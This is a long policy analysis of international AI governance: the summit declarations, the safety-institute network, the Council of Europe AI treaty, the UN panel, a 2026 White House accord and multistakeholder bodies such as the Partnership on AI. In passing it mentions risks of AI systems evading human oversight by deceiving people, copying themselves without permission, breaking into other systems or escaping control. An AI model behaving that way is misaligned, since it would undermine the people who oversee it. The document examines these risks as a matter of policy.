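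State politicians could still slow the process, as Republican governors did in 2025 when they opposed their own party's moratorium. At the Assembly, more than 50 organisations launched a Pro-Human AI Coalition aimed at the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. Its members will have to ask for particular bills, and Republican legislators who support them may have to disagree with Trump.

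## What did governments give up to keep the AI summits together?

Governments that want an international agreement on frontier AI need the US government's support as much as American campaigners do, because most of the leading companies are American. Governments held four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The first declaration had 29 signatories and the fourth had 92, but the later texts contained much less about danger.

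Governments gave up a shared description of the worst risks and a plan to work out when those risks became unacceptable. They had no legal obligations to give up, because none of the four declarations was binding.

### Four summits, five texts

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also mentions bias, privacy and help for poorer countries. Governments promised only to identify the risks they had in common and develop "respective" policies, which could differ from one country to another.

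The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two texts. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals and calls for the protection of "democratic values". Ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes two kinds of severe risk: a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. MLex (2024) noted that China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreement.

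The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be severe unless reduced. One threshold might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and a model that reached it would need specific safeguards before release. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Dangers it names | What they undertook |
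|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | To identify shared risks and develop their own policies |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | A "broad range of risks" | To support safety institutes and joint research |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with weapons, and systems that evade oversight | To work on thresholds for severe risk |
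| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, with China but without the US or UK | Mainly inequality, market concentration and threats to reliable information | To continue discussions and study AI's effects on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with the US and China | "Potential security aspects", which it doesn't specify | To take note of voluntary initiatives |

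The Paris statement contains no risk thresholds, so companies were still deciding for themselves how much risk was too much. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, had promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds and publish safety frameworks. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that many had done so by the Paris summit, but none presented its framework there.

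### Why the US and UK refused the Paris text

France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to its "AI Action Summit", while Britain had limited its summit to 100 people. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and discuss culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. CSIS points out that the larger guest list made it much harder to reach agreement.

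The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), praises the earlier summits for their work on safety but says very little else about it. It refers repeatedly to the United Nations, and also to gender equality, linguistic diversity and the environment. A note limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with a list of its signatories.

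*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. If the report is right, only existential risk was left out. The Americans reportedly also disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity. Vice-President Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

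Britain complained that the declaration said too little. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of it, but found it unclear on global governance and weak on the harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). His comment is fair, but a government can also refuse to sign a declaration because of what it leaves out.

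Several other governments also did not sign the text, though their absence attracted little attention. Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: the US, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

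Adding every missing subject would not have solved this. A section on security might have satisfied Britain, but the Americans would still have objected to the passages on the UN and the environment, which other signatories wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that it would be a mistake for the Indian summit to cover extreme risks, present harms and economic growth together, because the communities concerned with each would quarrel and the result would be weak.

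### How the Delhi text won Washington and Beijing

India chose to seek a broad group of signatories, and its government prepared the wording in advance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, dated 10 February, that is almost identical to the final text. The organisers had expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but waited until Saturday to collect more signatures, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), published in Free Malaysia Today.

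In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The terms "safety", "risk", "harm", "human rights" and "United Nations" don't appear. The endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also take note of a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, a network of scientific institutions and several other projects, none of which they have to join.

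This made the text acceptable to the US government, which had rejected the Paris text. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The US also signed a separate declaration with India that was closer to its own views and favoured an approach friendly to entrepreneurs.

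China had endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts and had little reason to refuse this declaration, which promises respect for national sovereignty and wider access to AI. China sent so few people to the summit that Time described it as all but absent. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. These enemies could sign the same text because it did not require them to do anything for each other. In Sunstein's terms, the signatories agreed on a formula that leaves almost every decision open.

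Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had refused to sign the earlier text because it said too little about global governance and national security, and the Delhi text says no more about either. Britain may have preferred to side with the Americans both times, though the public record doesn't prove that.

AFP counted 86 countries as signatories, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations. Adding the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development to AFP's count gives 88. The ministry's list has 92 names, probably because four more countries joined after the summit.

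### Was the Delhi declaration too generic?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the promises were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build binding law on them. But the text gives them little to build on, because a phrase like "potential security aspects" is too vague to turn into a testing requirement, as a legislator could do with the Seoul ministers' two severe risks.

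The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, they agreed to say which risks they would not accept. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that in Delhi, participating companies promised to help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. That evidence would be useful to the union in the invented coalition, but much less useful to the nonprofit.

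The organisers had a serious case for a broader meeting. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said they wanted to democratise the summit, and about 300,000 people attended. The number of African countries endorsing the summit text rose from three at Bletchley to twelve at Delhi. Many governments worry less about an AI catastrophe than about paying foreign companies for systems that don't work in their languages, or about having no access to AI at all. If the summits had ignored these concerns, those governments would have thought they were only for countries that already had the technology.

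India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also maintained that safety and trust were "at the centre", as Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI* reported. The speeches and side events give that claim some support, as does Yoshua Bengio's presentation of the International AI Safety Report in Delhi, but the declaration does not.

The American change of government in January 2025 explains the weaker texts at least as well as the breadth-depth model, which predicts that texts weaken as more countries sign them. Bletchley's 28 countries included China and still named catastrophic harm, but a meeting of the same 28 in 2026 would have had to satisfy Kratsios. With only four summits, and a different host and political climate each time, we can't separate the two causes. The Delhi summit did preserve the habit of meeting. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva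 in 2027, though some European officials had told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

### The institutes that dropped "safety" from their name

After Bletchley, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission met in San Francisco and formed a network of their institutes and similar offices. China and India did not join.

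The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches including how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. At the network's launch, NIST, the US standards agency, announced the results of a first joint test, a joint statement on assessing risks, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

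Then the members' priorities changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US later renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as reflecting "evolving priorities". All ten members stayed, and Britain became the coordinator.

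| | Mission in 2024 | Work since the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A common understanding of safety risks and how to reduce them | Agreed ways to measure what advanced AI can do |
| Testing | Common practices, with possible joint exercises | A guide to automated tests |
| What the results mean | Shared approaches to interpretation | Outside the guide's scope |
| Other countries | Active engagement with every region | Advice to test across languages and cultures |

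The members have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre wants practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Britain's AI minister spoke of trust. As with Sunstein's speed limit, they can agree on how to run a test without settling which reason is best.

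In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Most of the agreed points, described in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, are sensible and undramatic. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. One open question was whether evaluations should use "risk models", explanations of how the ability being tested could lead to actual harm. In 2024 the network had treated the study of risks as part of its purpose, so leaving this question open was a considerable retreat.

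The first joint guide followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It explains how to choose a test, check the automatic marking against human judgement and keep a record of every change. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator who writes a poor prompt may report that a model can't do something when it can.

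Suppose the British and Japanese institutes test the same model on the same biology questions, and one reports 40 per cent and the other 65. If the difference comes from their prompts, the guide should help them find out. It won't help them decide whether a model that scores 65 per cent is too dangerous to release, because it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

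The guide also mostly leaves out tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. This is a large gap, since the Hugging Face incident involved agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give agents particular attention next. It also describes three papers by individual members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test when money is short. None is mainly about the dispute over risk models.

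The narrower purpose kept the US in a technical body with nine partners even as the US rejected global governance elsewhere. The body produced a common method within eight months, which is useful because any government that later wants thresholds will need measurements that others trust. But the members no longer promise to agree on what the measurements mean, so each government can interpret the same number in the way that suits it.

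### A treaty with options

The Council of Europe tried a different solution, a binding treaty under which governments don't all accept the same duties. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The US, Canada, Japan and Israel were among the non-members that helped negotiate it.

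Negotiators disagreed about two subjects in particular. The Americans, with some support, wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities unless a state chose to extend it to companies. The European Commission and many civil society groups wanted companies included. Governments also wanted to keep their security services out of it. The final text handles each kind of activity differently:

| Activity | What a member state must do |
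|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations |
| AI used by other companies | Address the risks, either by applying the treaty's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures" |
| National security | Nothing under the treaty, though the activities must respect international law |
| National defence | Nothing, because it falls outside the treaty |
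| Research before release | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The rule on companies resembles the treaties Gilligan describes, in which states take on different obligations. A state must declare which option it has chosen, so its partners and its own citizens can see and criticise the choice. A state that picks "other appropriate measures" still has to address the risks, and it can choose the fuller option later.

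The security exemption works differently because it leaves the same gap in every member's obligations. A state that would have accepted limits on its intelligence agencies' AI surveillance gets no promise that the others will limit theirs. Civil society critics thought the treaty left out some of the most dangerous uses of AI, and it is hard to disagree. The negotiators could reply that many governments would not have signed without the exemption, and that existing human rights law still applies to those agencies.

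The US, the UK and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By late 2025, more than a year after the treaty opened for signature, the options had attracted more than a dozen signatories, but the treaty still lacked the ratifications needed to bind any of them.

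### The United Nations panel and dialogue

No summit can match the UN's membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on the evidence. The report should be relevant to policy but must not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss it, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

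The consensus ended when the General Assembly had to appoint the experts. In February 2026 it approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it as a step towards "science-led governance". Later the same month the US endorsed the Delhi declaration, so its objection was to a standing UN body rather than to every widely supported text.

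The General Assembly asked the two co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue only to summarize the discussion, so governments did not have to negotiate a common declaration. A co-chairs' summary can record that some governments want binding limits and others oppose them, whereas the Delhi text had to leave out whatever any important signatory disliked. However, nobody has to act on a summary. The arrangement gives small states a regular hearing and a common source of evidence, but the country with the most advanced AI companies can ignore both.

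### Smaller groups for particular issues

Some governments have decided not to wait for everyone. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, recommended "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. A country might work with one group on testing, another on chips and a third on children's safety.

The US-led Pax Silica is already a group of this kind. It deals with the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. In November 2026 ten countries signed a declaration to protect those supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The members don't need to agree about what makes AI safe, because they share an interest in depending less on China.

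Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best case for small groups on safety. After the Paris summit, he argued that the most severe risks need their own channels that include technical and security experts. Britain and the US could start by testing models together before release and add allied countries later. He expected a narrow agenda to suit the Trump administration better than a broad one, since it would cover a few advanced models and require little regulation of anything else. He also thought that countries on good terms with both China and the West could help the two sides develop a common understanding of the risks.

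Singapore has been doing something like this. It organised a second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's safety institute. The Chinese government does not belong to the network of institutes. Chinese researchers can still exchange ideas with the network's members in Singapore, but they can't make commitments on Beijing's behalf.

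Middle-sized countries can also put pressure on companies by setting common conditions for entry to their markets, as LaForge and Orr proposed. Suppose a developer would have to spend $2 billion a year to meet a safety standard, and earns $0.5 billion a year in each of six countries. If one country imposes the standard, the company will leave. If all six do, it stands to lose $3 billion a year and will comply. If three drop out, it stands to lose only $1.5 billion and will leave the other three. The six countries don't need to agree on philosophy, but each has to turn down any offer of investment in return for an exemption.

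This pressure affects only companies that want to sell in those markets. It would have little effect on a Chinese developer that serves customers at home, or on an American one that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers. For many subjects, this limit doesn't matter much. Six countries can protect their own children from a harmful chatbot whatever the American and Chinese governments decide, but they can't protect them from an engineered pathogen or an escaped AI system that comes from a country outside the group.

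## What happens when companies and their critics sit on the same body?

An AI company knows more about its own models than any outsider does, and it can change them without waiting for a law. Governments and campaigners therefore often work with companies they distrust. In the invented coalition, the union, the church federation and the nonprofit could learn from the company what happens after an incident, and the company might get a rule it can accept. The risk is capture, in which a body comes to serve the companies it should restrain.

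### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to advise it on ethical questions about AI. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named the members, who included the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. They could criticise Google's policies but could not block them.

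Google wanted the first meeting to test its draft policy on facial recognition. Bryson (2019) recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the company had set aside a whole day for it, and that the staff she spoke to seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. They told her they had chosen people who would criticise bluntly but also listen and change their minds.

Within days the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019). On 1 April a group of employees published a letter against James, whom they considered hostile to transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. The employees accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over these groups' wellbeing, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the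 removal of Kay Cole James*. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Floridi called James's appointment "a grave error" and hoped she would resign, in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

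Google's council never met, so nobody knows whether its members could have agreed about facial recognition. The dispute was over whether James should be on it. Heritage Foundation and ACLU staff both attended the 2026 meeting in New Orleans, but nobody there had to endorse the result. James, by contrast, would have been advising Google on facial recognition, which could identify the people the employees were worried about. The employees also wanted Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions, so they were complaining about power as well as values.

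### How an expert group lost its red lines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI finished its work despite its members' disagreements. The 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, and they spent nine months on ethics guidelines, which the Commission presented in April 2019. The group wrote the guidelines itself but could not make anyone follow them.

One of the members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist from the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, systems that people could no longer understand or control. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president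 of Nokia, gently asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on also removing the phrase "red lines". The final text used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

Metzinger had made the same complaint three weeks before publication in slides for the European Parliament, where he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and found no real substance in their concrete recommendations (Metzinger, 2019). Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports much of his account. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, she says that industry members played down the risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, got the phrase "red lines" taken out. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, including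 systems that might one day escape human control, also disappeared. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with some of the lost text, shared his disappointment.

This account comes mainly from the side that lost. A company representative might say that "non-negotiable" didn't suit a document that 52 people had to negotiate, or that a list of bans belonged in a law. Neither argument explains why a group with a mandate to draw red lines ended up without any.

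Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, and he stayed in the group. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI policy. He and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

Part of the list later became law. The group's second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, and the EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. The legislators who adopted the ban didn't need Digitaleurope's consent. The Act doesn't cover military AI, so it doesn't include the red line on weapons. We also can't tell how much the experts contributed to the ban, since many campaigners outside the group wanted it too.

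### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It brings companies together with campaigners and researchers to work out good practice, and its founders gave companies and nonprofits equal numbers of board seats. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat (2020). It published research and recommendations, but members did not have to follow the recommendations.

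The digital rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership on AI in 2019, hoping to help create ways to hold companies to account. It said at the time that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. When it resigned in October 2020, it wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and didn't expect the Partnership's work ever to match that position.

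The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said some companies had already made small changes, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the subject internally, but she wouldn't name the companies, so outsiders couldn't check whether this was true.

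The Partnership took no position on facial recognition, and Lyons said it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. But it had opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial. Amazon and Microsoft were well-known sellers of facial recognition, while the pretrial tools came mostly from other suppliers. The companies' products may have determined the Partnership's positions. That would explain these two cases better than a general reluctance to take sides, though two cases don't prove it.

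In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to American police. Outside pressure had apparently achieved what Access Now had not in a year as a member of the Partnership. But membership did not stop the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, from leading or supporting campaigns for bans.

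The Partnership is still working on standards. OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the first supporters of its 2023 framework for AI-generated media, and it later published case studies of how some supporters had applied the framework. It also issued guidance on releasing large AI models in 2023 and a paper on detecting failures in AI agents while they are running in 2025. These documents give engineers specific guidance, but following it is voluntary.

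### A voluntary code backed by a law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but companies that reject it still have to obey the AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the code describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the experts' separate workshops with AI developers gave the industry privileged access.

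*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It requires them to assess four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company that signs can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

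Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest harmful to innovation, Outlook Business (2025) reported. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, none of them a large Chinese developer.

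Meta's refusal did less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary agreement, because Meta still has to satisfy the Commission some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or up to about $6 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The threat of fines probably explains why so many rivals signed a text that none of them controlled.

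Companies still have an advantage now that the drafting is over. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Its discussions could affect what vague clauses require in practice, and the campaigners who commented on the drafts are not signatories.

### An accord without critics

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had proposed it and circulated the draft, according to reports collected by Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Each company promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

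- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord contained no penalties or timetable, and Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to dates when they met officials on 3 December. They will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

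Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. So anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to find out what the auditor looked at. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish anything.

The White House wrote its accord without the companies' critics, and no union, church or consumer group signed it. The Future of Life Institute had earlier kept the companies out of New Orleans. In October Trump's AI task force said it would talk to consumer and civil liberties groups, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, but the accord had already been written. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella,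 Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives among those who attended but did not sign.

| Company | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed in full | Attended but did not sign |
| Meta | Refused | Signed, after its chief executive drafted it |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
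| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |

Meta rejected the code in Brussels, but a year later it accepted outside auditors under the accord in Washington. The accord doesn't cover copyright, and under it Meta answers to its own board rather than to a regulator. Amazon and Microsoft accepted the code but not the accord, so neither list of signatories is a ranking of how much companies care about safety.

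### The record of older bodies

In the 2000s, governments demanded user data from Google, Microsoft and Yahoo or asked them to censor search results. Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence in 2005. In 2008 the three companies joined human rights groups, investors and academics to found the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Company members promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments make such demands. Independent assessors examine how each company keeps its promise, and the GNI's board, which includes the companies' critics, judges the result.

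Reporters Without Borders took part in the talks but refused to endorse the principles because it thought they would still allow another case like Shi Tao's. EFF joined and stayed for five years, then resigned in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It said that secrecy laws prevented the companies from telling other members what the government had made them do, and that no audit, however independent, would uncover it. EFF didn't accuse the companies of bad faith, but it could no longer endorse joint statements that relied on knowledge it didn't have.

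In January 2014 the GNI announced that its three founding companies were complying with its principles, though American secrecy law kept the assessors from seeing how the companies handled national security demands. The judgement may have been right about what the assessors saw, but it left out the subject that had made EFF leave. An auditor hired under the White House accord could face the same restriction if a company's most sensitive work is for the military or an intelligence agency.

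MSI Integrity, an American nonprofit that began at Harvard Law School, spent a decade evaluating bodies like the GNI and at first assumed it could help them improve. Its 2020 report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, covered 40 international initiatives, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, that set standards for business on matters affecting human rights. The researchers compared the initiatives' rules on membership, decisions, monitoring and complaints, and drew on interviews and earlier studies. About 13 per cent included the people they were meant to protect, such as workers or local residents, in their governing bodies. Many set narrow standards and often had inadequate methods for detecting abuse. The researchers found little evidence that the initiatives were protecting people effectively.

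MSI Integrity thought initiatives that bring companies and their critics together could still be useful for learning and building trust, but that governments should not treat them as a substitute for regulation. The evidence supports this view better than it would support calling all 40 failures, because the researchers mostly studied how the initiatives were designed and could not compare companies' conduct with what it would have been without them. An initiative with poor rules may still have changed a few managers' minds.

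An agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh shows that companies and their critics can do better. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. Unions and brands had equal numbers on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided the chair. A union could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2016 two global union federations brought cases against two brands. Both brands settled, one of them for more than $2 million. Inspectors visited more than 1,600 factories, and the owners fixed most of the hazards the inspectors found. However, a building's safety is easier to inspect than an AI model, and the brands signed only after a disaster.

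### Values, power or authority?

Conflicting values do not seem to be the main cause of failure, though they explain some departures. Conflict ended Google's council before the members could do any work, and Access Now referred to "radically differing views" within the Partnership. But the EU expert group had the same kinds of disagreement and still finished its text, and clothing brands and unions worked together on fire doors while in open conflict over wages. Bodies with similar members do not necessarily do better, either. The White House accord, whose signatories have more in common than the members of any of the other bodies, has the fewest obligations to outsiders.

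Unequal power explains the expert group's guidelines better. The ethicists were a small minority, Digitaleurope represented 65 large companies, and the text changed in the industry's favor. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* adds that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, so outsiders couldn't see who had a conflict of interest. But power doesn't depend only on numbers. Nonprofits made up more than half of the Partnership's members, yet companies still decided what to do with their own products. At Google, employees who had no seat on the council held the power because the company needed them to keep working.

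The third explanation is that most of these bodies can't bind anyone.

| Body | Who judges a company's conduct | What a company risks by ignoring the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Criticism from its own advisers |
| EU expert group | Nobody | Nothing, unless a recommendation becomes law |
| Partnership on AI | Nobody | Criticism from other members |
| Global Network Initiative | The board, after an independent assessment | Its membership and reputation |
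| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission | Closer scrutiny, and fines if it breaks the AI Act |
| Bangladesh Accord | Arbitrators | A binding award |

This explanation fits the results best. The two arrangements with legal force are also the two where a company can't simply walk away from a decision it dislikes. But there are only seven cases, and authority isn't independent of power. Companies join weak bodies partly because those bodies are weak, and if the expert group's red lines had been legally binding, the industry would presumably have fought them harder. Authority can also make a bad text worse. If companies dominate the drafting and a government enforces the result, critics will find it harder to change.

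Metzinger's group is the clearest example of something like capture, because its members had a mandate to set limits and dropped them after industry members objected, though some would call that an ordinary compromise. "Capture" fits the Partnership less well, because companies founded it to develop good practice, not to restrain themselves. Google's council ended too soon for anyone to capture it.

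### Should a critic stay?

Critics who stay on the body learn how it makes decisions. The public knows how the red lines disappeared only because Metzinger and Pachl took part. A boycott would also have given the industry more freedom.

A member can also influence a company's decisions early, when they are easier to change. Bryson's council would have discussed Google's policy on facial recognition before it was final. She argued that technology companies can't just wait for the law, because they already know about dangers that legislators haven't considered. Some standards are also better when companies help to write them. An engineer can point out that a proposed test would take six months or miss the most dangerous behaviour, and a code that doesn't address such problems may create paperwork without improving safety.

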